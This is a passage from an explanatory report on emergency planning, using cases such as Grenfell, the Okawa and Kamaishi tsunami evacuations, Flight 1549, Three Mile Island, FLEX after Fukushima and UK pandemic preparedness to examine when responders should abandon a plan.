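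At Grenfell, where the fire killed 72 people, the flames got out of the flat and spread around the outside of the concrete building through its new plastic-filled cladding, in full view of the street. The public inquiry's first report concluded that the fire service should have withdrawn its stay-put advice between 1:30 and 1:50 a.m., according to Apps, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*. The service did not do so until 2:47. According to Inside Housing, the report said the need to get everyone out under supervision, to keep deaths as low as possible, should have been "obvious" by 1:50.

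The delay was partly a failure to believe the evidence. The inquiry found that the London Fire Brigade was reluctant to believe that a building could breach building regulations. Its first report described "stay put" as an article of faith within the brigade, "so powerful that to depart from it was unthinkable". A commander with that belief may see fire on the outside of a tower and still not conclude that the flats inside are no longer safe.

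Changing course was also difficult in practice. Government guidance advised fire services to prepare contingency plans for particular buildings, including an evacuation plan in case "stay put" became untenable. But the tower had only one staircase and no fire alarm panel from which to order everyone out. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports that Barbara Lane, an expert witness, did not think the decision was easy but was particularly concerned about the 41 minutes between the declaration of a major incident at 2:06 and the change in advice.

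Many residents left before the advice changed. STV News' *'Stay put' advice at Grenfell 'may have cost lives'* reports that 187 people, about 64% of those in the building, had got out by 2:47, leaving roughly 105 inside. Richard Millett, the inquiry's lead lawyer, suggested that withdrawing the advice at that point may have been a formality because it was too late to make much difference. This supports the criticism of the delay, but nobody can calculate how many people died because of the advice by assuming that everyone would have escaped if the brigade had changed it earlier.

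### Two responses to one tsunami

An earthquake struck off northeastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, while children were at school. Okawa Elementary School stood beside a river in Ishinomaki, about four kilometers from the sea. The city's hazard map put the school outside the area a tsunami was likely to flood, and the city had designated it as a shelter for local people.

The teachers brought the children out to the playground, as they would in any earthquake, and kept them there for about 45 minutes. Some people suggested climbing the hill behind the school, but the teachers worried about falling trees and unstable ground. The tsunami instructions in the school's emergency manual were only to go to open land or a park, with no specific place named. Radio broadcasts had been warning of a large tsunami, and several minutes before it arrived, a city loudspeaker van passed, announcing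 that the sea had come over the coast. The group finally set off for slightly higher ground by a bridge, a route that took them toward the river. The water caught them on the way and killed 74 children and ten teachers.

Japanese courts disagreed about which mistake was decisive. In 2016 a district court blamed the teachers for responding too slowly to the van's warning and not choosing the hill. In 2018 a higher court put more weight on what the school and the city had failed to do before the earthquake. It held that they should have questioned the map, given how close the school was to the river, and named a safe refuge in the manual. On that view, the teachers should never have had to make up an evacuation route with only minutes left. The supreme court let the 2018 ruling stand in 2019.

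Farther north in Kamaishi, an elementary school and a junior high school stood side by side near the sea, also outside the flood zone on their city's map. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had spent several years working with the city's schools. He taught pupils not to trust the map's assumptions, to do the best they could in the conditions they met, and to be the first to run.

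The junior high pupils ran as soon as the shaking allowed. The younger children had begun to gather on an upper floor, but followed when they saw the older ones leaving. They all reached the agreed meeting place, noticed that the slope behind it was crumbling, and went on to a higher one. They climbed further as the wave came in. The wave flooded both schools and the first meeting place. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived, and the few who died were not in their schools' care at the time.

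| | Okawa | Kamaishi |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | The school was outside the flood zone and safe as a shelter | The schools, and later the first meeting place, were safe |
| Cue | Tsunami warnings on the radio, then the loudspeaker van | The earthquake itself, then the crumbling slope |
| Time before people moved | About 45 minutes from the earthquake, and a few minutes from the van's warning | A few minutes from the earthquake, and almost at once at the meeting place |

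What happened in Kamaishi was mostly the result of preparation, though people often describe it as a triumph of improvisation. The pupils had practiced running to high ground, and the earthquake was the signal to start, so they did not have to decide whether the map was right before they left. They improvised the last part of the route using a rule they already had, to keep going higher if they could.

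The contrast with Okawa is instructive but not a controlled comparison. The Kamaishi schools were closer to the sea, which made the danger easier to imagine, and the younger children had teenagers to follow. Practice also did not protect everyone in the district. Many adults went to a local disaster prevention center that residents knew from evacuation drills, although the city had not designated it as a tsunami refuge. Water filled the building, and well over a hundred people are thought to have died there.

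### Half a checklist over the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an entry in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, the first officer was flying until the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over about 12 seconds after the impact. Five seconds later, Sullenberger called for the checklist for the failure of both engines.

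The checklist was three pages long. SKYbrary notes that its designers had assumed both engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where pilots would have time to restart them. The aircraft was at about 3,000 feet. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the low altitude and lack of time meant that the pilots finished only nine of the 15 steps in the first of the checklist's three parts, and none in the other two.

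The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, approved of the crew's decision to use the checklist. NTSB (2010) found that it did not fully apply but was the most applicable one available. No other checklist in the handbook covered both a failure to restart the engines and a landing on water.

The first officer followed the checklist and lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were too damaged to recover. If the pilots had known this, the NTSB says, they could have moved on to other critical tasks, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to diagnose such a complicated fault in flight. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before he asked for the checklist. This kept the electrical systems running and preserved the automatic protection against a stall, and the NTSB concluded that it improved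 the landing.

About a minute after the birds struck, Sullenberger told air traffic control that the plane might end up in the Hudson River. It landed there about two and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The cue was obvious, because both engines had failed close to the ground. The pilots also didn't have to choose between the checklist and their own judgment, because one read the checklist while the other flew the plane and looked for somewhere to land.

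Afterwards, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers develop a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude and that airlines be required to use it, rather than leaving future crews to improvise.

### The improvisations people remember

Flight 1549 became famous as the "Miracle on the Hudson", but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was wary of that story. It credited the pilots' decisions and the work of the cabin crew, but wrote that the success of the landing "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances". The weather was clear, the water was calm, and boats were close by. The plane also happened to carry rafts and other equipment for long flights over water, although the route did not require it. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* lists this equipment among the reasons that people survived. With rough water or fewer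 boats, the same decisions might have led to many deaths, and fewer people would now cite them as a model.

This is a form of *survivorship bias*, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived a selection process. When an improvisation works, people call it leadership or presence of mind. When it fails, investigators may record it as a violation or a human error, and nobody lists it as an improvisation. Even successful departures may go unreported, as when the firefighters hid their park pond rescue.

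Such lists leave out failures like TransAsia Airways Flight 235, a propeller plane that took off from Taipei on February 4, 2015. One of its two engines lost power about 37 seconds after takeoff. The plane could fly on the other engine, and the airline had a sound procedure for this situation: the pilots had to identify the failed engine and confirm it with each other before touching the controls. Within seconds, the captain began to reduce power on the wrong engine. The first officer asked him to wait and cross-check, but they went on to shut down the good engine. By the time the captain realized the mistake, it was too late to restart it. The plane crashed into a river, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

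Taiwan's accident investigators found that the crew had not followed the procedure. The captain took a hasty shortcut without carefully deciding that the procedure was unsuitable, so he was hardly improvising in the strict sense. But he acted at once on his own reading of the situation, which admirers of improvisation often praise. Sullenberger acted just as quickly when he started the generator, but that step was useful whatever was wrong with the engines. The Taipei captain's action was safe only if his diagnosis was correct.

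Selection bias also distorts the case against procedures. Grenfell and Okawa were investigated at length because people followed instructions, or waited for them, and died. No comparable inquiry takes place when a fire stays in one flat while the neighbors remain safely indoors, or when pilots correctly identify a failed engine and land. Counting only the disasters therefore leads people to underestimate how often a plan works.

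The simulator studies are more useful for judging how often crews choose correctly, because they include every crew that took part. In the nuclear study, the two crews that wrongly skipped emergency injection gave the same explanation as the five that were right to skip it, so an observer could not have told from their reasoning alone which crews had the leak.

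## Can a plan be written for a threat nobody has foreseen?

Unlike an earlier generation of operators, the crews in the nuclear simulators had procedures for protecting the reactor while they were still trying to find out what was wrong with it. The American nuclear industry had rewritten its instructions this way after an accident in which operators confidently acted on a mistaken explanation.

A planner cannot describe a threat that nobody has foreseen. But very different threats can endanger the same things, cut off the same supplies or call for the same skills, and a planner can prepare for those effects in advance. These plans still rest on assumptions that can fail.

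### The wrong diagnosis at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to let out excess pressure stuck open, and reactor coolant escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

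The pressure fell, but steam forming elsewhere in the reactor circuit pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, and the water level there rose. The operators had learned in training that a leak would lower both pressure and water level, and that they must never let the pressurizer fill completely. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse.

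A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there also misread the rising level, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. After Three Mile Island, the industry could have written a procedure for this particular fault, but plants would still have relied on *event-based procedures*, which operators can use only after diagnosing the cause of the emergency. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even the right procedure was little help if the equipment it called for was broken. Designers could keep adding events to the list, but they could not cover every combination of failures.

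### Six functions in order of priority

The industry responded with the *symptom-based procedure*, which ties instructions to measurable conditions so that operators can use it before they know the cause. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes how this worked at a plant in Alabama. The designers started with the three physical barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the sealed circuit that holds the reactor coolant, and the containment building. From these they derived six *critical safety functions* that a crew must maintain to preserve the barriers.

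| Priority | Function | What the crew must do | Main readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | Keep the nuclear chain reaction shut down | Neutron detectors |
| 2 | Core cooling | Keep enough coolant around the fuel to carry heat away | Temperature where coolant leaves the core, reactor pressure |
| 3 | Heat sink | Pass that heat on through the steam generators | Water level, pressure and water supply in the steam generators |
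| 4 | Integrity | Avoid cracking the reactor vessel through high pressure or sudden cooling | Reactor pressure and temperature |
| 5 | Containment | Keep the containment building intact | Pressure, radiation and water level inside it |
| 6 | Inventory | Keep the amount of coolant within normal limits | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the vessel |

The order follows the barriers from the inside out. The chain reaction comes first because the emergency cooling systems can remove only the heat that radioactive material gives off after a shutdown, and a core still producing power would overwhelm them. Core cooling and the heat sink come next because even that heat can quickly damage the fuel. Water inventory comes last because it covers only modest departures from normal. The crew will already have seen any shortage that endangers the core when they checked core cooling.

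For each function, the crew works through a *status tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. Each route through the tree ends in a color. Red means the function is in jeopardy and the crew must act immediately. Orange means the function is severely challenged and the crew must act promptly. Yellow means the function is not fully satisfied, and green means it is.

The first tree turns red if a reactor that should be shut down is producing more than 5% of its normal power. The core cooling tree turns red if at least five sensors read above 1,200°F. The designers required five because a faulty sensor can read too high. The heat sink tree turns red if no steam generator has an adequate water level and the total flow of replacement water is no more than 377 gallons a minute.

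Color takes precedence over the order of the functions. If core cooling and containment are both red, the crew deals with core cooling first, but it deals with a red for containment before any orange. On a red, the operators stop the event-based procedure they are following and start the one for restoring that function. On an orange, they finish checking all six trees and then turn to the most important orange. On a yellow, they decide what to do.

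Suppose coolant is escaping and the crew cannot find the leak. The chain reaction has stopped, so the first tree is green. The second is yellow because the water leaving the core is close to boiling, so the crew knows to keep the emergency injection running. If five sensors pass 700°F, this tree turns orange, and at 1,200°F it turns red. Each color leads to instructions for restoring the cooling that the operators can follow without knowing which pipe has broken.

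The pressurizer level misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Farley's crews would have checked it in the last of the six trees. Near the start, they would have checked reactor pressure and core temperature, which would have shown within minutes that the coolant was beginning to boil. The comparison is rough, because Three Mile Island had a different make of reactor and a yellow would have left its operators free to carry on. An orange or red would have come only about two hours in. Even then the crew might have struggled to see it, because the plant's computer printed question marks instead of core temperatures above 700°F.

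### What the readings leave out

Plants continued to diagnose accidents. Farley's operators first checked that the automatic safety systems had worked and tried to identify the fault. If they identified it, they used an event-based procedure. They used the status trees alongside these procedures as a last line of defense against combinations of failures that the procedures did not cover.

A crew still needs to find the cause eventually. In the hidden leak that Roth and colleagues simulated, coolant escaped into a system outside the containment building, where the emergency pumps could not collect and reuse it. Operators who kept injecting water without finding the leak would have protected the core for a time, but would have emptied the supply tank.

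Symptoms can also mislead. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report, concluded that the industry's new approach could work in theory but warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who watch only a few functions may reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. A remedy for one function may also endanger another. Farley's designers wanted crews to minimize some of the actions called for when core cooling was red, because rapidly lowering the pressure in the steam generators, for example, could chill the reactor vessel and risk cracking it.

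The method depends on instruments, which are less accurate in a building full of steam and radiation. Under normal conditions, Farley's crews could treat core cooling as satisfactory if the coolant was at least 23°F below its boiling point. If conditions inside containment were bad, the required margin rose to 189°F at Unit 1 and 223°F at Unit 2.

The list of functions may be incomplete too. Farley's six cover the reactor but not the pools where plants store used fuel, which can also overheat if cooling fails. Planners who write procedures around functions still have to know everything that needs protecting, even though they don't have to foresee every accident.

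No American power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is weak evidence that the new procedures work, because such accidents are rare and the industry also improved its control rooms and training after 1979.

### Portable pumps and generators after Fukushima

Symptom-based procedures are of little use to operators without readings or working pumps. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The company running the plant had prepared for one of about six meters. The water flooded most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, and workers took batteries out of cars to get a few gauges working.

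The workers then tried to improvise power and cooling from whatever they could find. They used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. Generator trucks arrived, and workers laid cable to connect one, but an explosion at Unit 1 the next afternoon damaged the cable just as it was becoming useful. Three reactors melted down despite these efforts.

At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometers south of Fukushima Daiichi, one power line from the grid survived. The tsunami had also disabled cooling equipment at Daini, and about 200 workers laid some nine kilometers of heavy cable by hand to power replacement motors. All four reactors reached a safe shutdown. The two plants did not face equal difficulties, but the comparison shows how much improvisation depends on what is available.

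In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and normal cooling, whatever the cause. The industry called its response FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases:

1. **Use what is already there.** Operators switch off less important equipment to make the batteries last, and cool the reactor with pumps that run on its own steam.
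2. **Connect the portable equipment.** Within hours, workers bring pumps and generators out of storage and attach them to connection points that the plant has already installed. They recharge the batteries and draw water from whatever source is available.
3. **Bring in more from outside.** Two national centers, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold further equipment that they can send to any plant within 24 hours.

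Each site keeps one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors, so a site with two reactors has three sets. Important connections have a backup elsewhere in case workers cannot reach the first. The national centers use standard fittings so that a generator doesn't arrive with the wrong plug.

The operators have to recognize that power will not return soon, but their work is then much the same whether the cause is a flood, an earthquake or sabotage. This is the main attraction of planning around resources. Of the five kinds of misfit, FLEX protects against a missing capability and, to some extent, against conditions that disable the responders.

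A plan that relies on portable pumps still depends partly on the cause of the emergency, because the pumps have to be protected from it. Planners had to decide how high floodwater might rise around a storage building and how strong an earthquake the building should withstand. A storm that blocks the roads could delay help from Memphis, and a site with too few staff might have nobody free to connect the generators. The design guidance also assumed that the station's batteries would work at first, but at two of the Fukushima units they did not. A portable pump may also be too small for a large break in the reactor's pipes.

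The NRC's commissioners disagreed about how much protection the equipment needed. After Fukushima, plants reassessed the floods and earthquakes they might face, and some found worse hazards than their designers had assumed. The commission's staff drafted a rule that would have required plants to account for the new estimates. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two for a weaker version, which left this to case-by-case review. No American plant has had the kind of accident that FLEX is for, so the evidence so far comes from drills, inspections and calculations.

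### From 15 scenarios to core capabilities

A country has to prepare for a much wider range of emergencies than a power plant, which has a short list of things that must not fail. National planners have turned to *capability-based planning*, preparing general abilities, such as testing or evacuation, that are useful in many scenarios.

After the September 11 attacks, US officials drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear bomb in a city and an anthrax release, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Officials worked out what responders would have to do in each scenario, then used those tasks to list the capabilities that states and cities should have. Planning therefore already used capabilities, but they depended on a fixed national list of mostly terrorist threats.

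In 2011 a presidential directive changed the approach. The National Preparedness Goal, which the government published that September, named 31 *core capabilities*, including public warning, search and rescue, and care for people who have lost their homes. The government added firefighting as a 32nd in 2015.

Each state now chooses the threats that concern it most instead of planning from the national list. It describes how those threats would affect its people and places, and sets a measurable target for each capability. Suppose an earthquake would leave 20,000 people in one state homeless and a flood would leave 5,000. The state would aim to shelter 20,000, and could then shelter the victims of many events it had not considered. The flood might still set the target for another capability, such as rescuing people by boat. The scenarios determine how much of each capability the state needs,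 but responders can open a shelter without first matching the emergency to one of them.

Officials can mistake having a capability for being able to use it. The Global Health Security Index, a 2019 comparison of 195 countries' defenses against epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both countries had excellent laboratories and researchers, but neither could test people and trace their contacts on the necessary scale when the coronavirus arrived. A list of capabilities can easily leave out whether agencies will cooperate and whether leaders will decide in time to use what they have.

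### Planning by route of transmission

Health planners have looked for something between a plan for one disease and a plan for any emergency. In April 2023 WHO launched an initiative called Preparedness and Resilience for Emerging Threats, which encourages countries to plan for groups of pathogens that spread in similar ways. It began with respiratory pathogens, including any that scientists have not yet discovered.

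How a disease spreads largely determines which measures are worth preparing. Masks and ventilation may slow a respiratory virus but do nothing against a disease carried by mosquitoes, and a disease that spreads through drinking water requires engineers to find and treat the source. Most of the work is the same for known and unknown pathogens that spread the same way, so a government can cover many diseases with a handful of plans.

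Officials then have to work out how the disease spreads, which can be difficult in the first weeks. On March 28, 2020, WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that people could catch the virus through the air, including at a distance in badly ventilated rooms. A general respiratory plan would still have covered the disease, but the early mistake affected which of the plan's measures people took most seriously. Many businesses put more effort into disinfecting surfaces than into ventilation.

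The UK adopted the same approach in March 2026, when the government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy of 2011, whose aims and narrow focus had served the country badly. Chris Wormald, then the health department's most senior civil servant, had already acknowledged that its "philosophy" had put too much weight on influenza, as Dunton (2023) reports in *DHSC perm sec admits ‘ready for flu, ready for anything’ shortcomings*. The Department of Health and Social Care had also told a parliamentary committee that nobody can predict the characteristics of a future pandemic, and argued for a "capabilities-based approach".

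Planners in all four UK nations now have to prepare for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) defines capabilities as equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that responders can adapt to different pathogens. The government still considers a respiratory virus the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but allows for bacteria and fungi, and for a disease that spreads by several routes at once.

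The UK government (2026) acknowledges, in the part of the strategy that applies to England, that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Officials are supposed to produce those plans by 2030, and three pieces of the work are relevant to threats nobody has foreseen.

The health department had a draft plan for a respiratory pandemic and intended to adapt it to the other four routes in 2026. It is also preparing a catalogue of measures that ministers could choose from, which they did not have in March 2020. The catalogue will include estimates of each measure's health benefits and costs to society. The options range from better ventilation to partial home-working and advice to stay at home, and officials are to consider how to vary them by age group.

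The third piece is a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill, due by March 2027. The government plans to write it in modules, so that ministers can pick the powers that suit a particular disease and ask Parliament to pass those. In 2020 officials based the Coronavirus Act on an unpublished Pandemic Influenza Bill, but found that the draft lacked some of the powers they needed. It still saved time, which is a modest point in favor of preparing something, even for a different disease.

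In its *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* (2026), the Faculty of Public Health supported the strategy's general approach but wanted several areas strengthened, beginning with leadership and decisions under uncertainty. A wider choice of measures makes those decisions more important, because somebody still has to choose which measures to use.

### Exercise Pegasus

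The government tested some of these ideas in Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. Thousands of people took part, from first responders to ministers. The three main exercise days were September 18, October 9 and October 30, 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). They covered, in turn, a disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. Participants therefore had to consider containment, which Exercise Cygnus had left out because it started too late in its outbreak.

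The disease in the exercise was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. According to the UK government's progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the organizers deliberately chose something unlike recent pandemics, and kept most of the details secret so that players would respond as they might to a real outbreak.

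The findings published so far are brief. The government says the exercise showed a need for clearer roles and guidance on who decides what, especially for local responders. It also showed that departments need to agree on which workers should get protective equipment first, and to learn more about which public measures suit each route of transmission. None of these problems depends on the particular virus, and the confusion about roles resembles what American officials found in Crimson Contagion six years earlier. Public Health Wales' *PHW EPRR Annual Report 25.26* (2026) describes using the lessons to revise the agency's emergency plan and pandemic arrangements.

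The full report had not appeared by early October 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the findings would follow in the winter. In July the government was still promising the report for winter 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Counted from the last main exercise day, the three months ended in January 2026. The government can argue that the exercise was not over until it had tested recovery, but for most of a year the public has had only the government's own summary of how the new approach performed.

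Pegasus also tested only one disease. The organizers designed it to produce lessons for other routes of transmission, but players used the draft respiratory plan, so the other four plans will need their own tests. WHO has been varying its scenarios too. On April 22 and 23, 2026, it ran Exercise Polaris II, in which 26 countries and territories and about 600 experts responded to a fictional new bacterium spreading around the world, according to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026).

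### Can a general plan be specific enough to use?

Critics of general plans reasonably worry that a plan meant to cover every threat will give responders nothing they can act on. A government can easily promise flexible capabilities without saying who will provide them, and the old influenza strategy had much the same fault.

A plan can be general about the threat and specific about the response. The old town of Düsseldorf, in Germany, has narrow lanes, about 300 bars and restaurants, and crowds that can block an ambulance. Since 2013 the city's fire service, police and other agencies have shared an emergency plan for the area that contains no scenarios. Their first actions depend on where an incident has happened, and only their later actions depend on what it is.

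A dispatcher picks a route based on the address. On Bolkerstrasse, crews use one entrance for numbers 1 to 25 and another for numbers 30 to 57. The police grade the crowds from A to C, and at grade C the ambulances stay outside while crews go in on foot and carry patients to numbered transfer points. The map also shows where each service should assemble and where nobody may normally park. Once commanders arrive and find out what has happened, they choose which of these points to use. They can now send reinforcements from other towns to a numbered point, such as point 17, rather than to landmarks such as "the snack stand", which strangers could not find.

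The same arrangements work for a heart attack or an explosion, and crews can expand the response if a small incident grows. Crews also seem to arrive several minutes sooner than before, according to fire service figures, though other changes may have contributed. The plan sets out evacuation routes but no criteria for ordering an evacuation, so it relies heavily on the commander's judgment. A needless evacuation is expensive because customers leave the restaurants without paying.

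Düsseldorf's method suits a small, crowded area that responders know well. Mapping a whole country this way would take far too much work, and predictable hazards such as floods or unexploded wartime bombs should still have their own plans. But the method shows that a plan without scenarios can be specific. Farley's procedures and FLEX show this too, since an instruction to supply more than 377 gallons of water a minute is very clear.

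### Paying for capabilities, and deciding how many to have

Paying for general capabilities is a harder problem. A finance ministry can estimate the cost of vaccinating 67 million people against influenza, but it cannot easily judge how much flexibility is enough. Often nobody is clearly responsible for these capabilities, and years may pass before anyone can show that they were useful.

The British government has tried to make pandemic preparations easier to pay for. Departments will estimate the costs of their response plans in advance. To reduce waste, the health service will use stockpiled protective equipment in its ordinary work where possible and replace what it uses. The government also plans to stockpile the chemicals and equipment needed for testing, in case supplies run short early in a pandemic.

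Capabilities with an everyday use are easier to maintain and defend. The government says it tested its Biothreats Radar, which combines disease reports from across departments, during Pegasus and then used it in a real hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Its account doesn't show how much difference the system made, but officials are more likely to notice faults in a tool they use on real outbreaks.

The strategy runs to 2030, but its future funding is less certain. The roughly £1 billion behind it covers only the current spending period, and later funding depends on later reviews. The Starmer government, which published the strategy, has since left office. Staff also leave, and Public Health Wales lists the loss of their experience of responding to a pandemic among its main risks. That loss may go unnoticed until the experience is needed, because an inventory records stockpiles but not what staff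 know.

Planners can't decide how much to buy without imagining a specific scenario. A country needs more hospital beds for a million patients than for 10,000, so planners can't calculate how many it needs for "any pandemic". American states therefore still use scenarios to set their targets, and nuclear planners had to choose a flood level for their storage buildings. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American infrastructure policy to move it from an "all-hazards" approach toward one based on assessed risks. The two approaches are more compatible than the order's wording suggests, because a state that prepares general capabilities still has to assess risks to decide how large they should be.

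Scenarios can help planners prepare for an unforeseen threat without dictating the response, provided that planners use several that differ in important ways. They may use one to set the number of hospital beds and learn from another that the beds are no use without a particular drug. An exercise can then use a threat that matches none of the scenarios, to test whether responders can combine what has been prepared in a new way. Pegasus partly did this, since its organizers avoided copying either influenza or COVID-19.

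British planners have been slower to vary the scenario they use to estimate scale. The reasonable worst case in the 2025 National Risk Register is an unmitigated respiratory pandemic in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital care and 840,000 die. Those figures are close to the 2011 figures for influenza, which also left out the effect of any response. They are useful for working out how many beds and masks a fast epidemic might require, but much less useful for a pandemic like HIV, which still has no vaccine or cure and whose patients need treatment for decades.

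## How should responders decide when to leave the plan, and who may decide?

A plan built around general capabilities still rests on assumptions, and someone has to notice when an assumption fails. Skilled people often notice late, or notice and keep following the plan anyway. Planners can't decide in advance when responders should leave the plan, but they can settle what to watch, how strong the evidence needs to be, and who may act on it.

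### Pressing on with a plan

In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents at US airlines in which the crew's behavior was a cause. It found "tactical decision errors" in 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined these cases for NASA and found a common pattern in which the crew continued with the original plan, such as a landing, although conditions suggested that another course would be more prudent. This is called *plan-continuation error*. According to SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias*, it accounted for almost 75% of the tactical decision errors in the 37 accidents.

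On June 1, 1999, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 1420 hurried to land at Little Rock, Arkansas, ahead of a thunderstorm, and kept going when the storm reached the airport first. The plane ran off the end of the runway and 11 people died. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes the accident partly to plan continuation, one of the most common themes in a study of 19 airline accidents. It argues that other skilled crews could make similar errors if they knew only what this crew knew at each moment.

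Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons why crews press on. The cues may be ambiguous, especially when conditions get worse gradually. Crews may underestimate a risk because the same action has worked before. Safety may conflict with other goals, such as arriving on time or saving fuel. And under stress, people find it harder to think through the consequences of their actions. Ambiguity and conflicting goals also make each other worse. A captain who diverts to another airport has to justify the cost, which is hard when the evidence is unclear, while landing at the planned destination needs no justification.

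This does not prove that pressing on is usually a mistake, since Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that they cannot know how often pilots continued in very similar conditions and landed safely. One plane may land without trouble just before a sudden change in the wind catches the next, so the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. They recommend instruments that show trends and how much time is left, for example before the fuel runs low. These help a crew see that a plan is failing, but the crew must still judge how much evidence is enough to abandon it.

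### How much doubt is enough?

A simple rule shows what that judgment depends on. It is only an illustration, and real responders will rarely have exact figures for it. Let *q* be the chance that the plan does not fit the crisis. Let *S* be the extra loss from keeping a plan that does not fit, and *A* the extra loss from dropping one that does. Responders who keep the plan can expect to lose *q* × *S* on average, and those who leave it can expect to lose (1 − *q*) × *A*. Leaving is better when the first figure is larger, which is the same as saying:

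*q* > *A* / (*A* + *S*)

Suppose *A* is 25 and *S* is 100, in whatever unit suits the crisis. The threshold is then 25/125, or 20%. If there is a 30% chance that the plan doesn't fit, the average loss is 30 from keeping it and 17.5 from leaving it, so responders should leave the plan even though it is probably right. At 10%, the average loss is 10 from keeping it and 22.5 from leaving it, so they should keep it.

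Delay changes the result when harm is growing. Suppose the harm would be 100 if responders dropped an unfit plan now, and doubles with each period they wait. The table shows the threshold for responders who must wait one or more periods for another chance to change course, with *A* still at 25.

| Periods until the next chance to change | Harm by then | *S*, the extra harm | Leave now if *q* exceeds |
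|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1.6% |

Infections in England were doubling about every four days in mid-March 2020, so the second row would have applied to a government that reviewed its strategy every eight days. More frequent reviews let responders wait for better evidence, but not for long, because after one period the next doubling would add 200 and the threshold would fall to 11%.

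The table also shows that the rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who claims that harm will keep doubling can justify dropping almost any plan over the slightest doubt. In a real crisis, that growth eventually slows. *A* can also grow, since a needless evacuation or lockdown does more harm each day it lasts.

The rule leaves out any option that keeps part of the plan. At a 15% chance of a misfit, the average loss is 15 from keeping the original plan and 21.25 from leaving it. If responders could follow the plan while preparing an alternative, and this added a fixed loss of 5 but halved the loss from a misfit, the average loss would be 12.5, less than either. The pilots of Flight 1549 did something like this when one worked through the engine checklist while the other looked for somewhere to land.

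The rule also leaves out how good the alternative is, although *S* depends on it. If the improvised response has an even chance of working, and otherwise does no better than the unfit plan, *S* falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 33%. The threshold would rise further if a weak alternative also increased the harm from dropping a sound plan. Orasanu and Martin think that decisions with no suitable option may be the hardest, because people get so little help from their surroundings.

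The chance that the plan does not fit the crisis is usually the hardest figure to estimate. In the nuclear simulator study, all seven crews that reached a step for starting emergency injection skipped it, and five were right. A crew in a real control room would not have known those odds. If a crew had known them and nothing else, skipping would have been the better choice unless a wrong skip did more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless injection.

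### Assumptions and signposts

Responders can judge a plan more easily if its writers have told them what would prove it wrong. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method for doing this, which the research organization RAND developed for the US Army. Planners usually apply it to a plan they have already written. It has five steps:

1. **List the assumptions** that the plan makes about the future, including any that nobody has written down.
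2. **Find the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.** An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the period the plan covers.
3. **Attach a signpost to each**, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is failing or in danger.
4. **Choose shaping actions**, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
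5. **Choose hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure.

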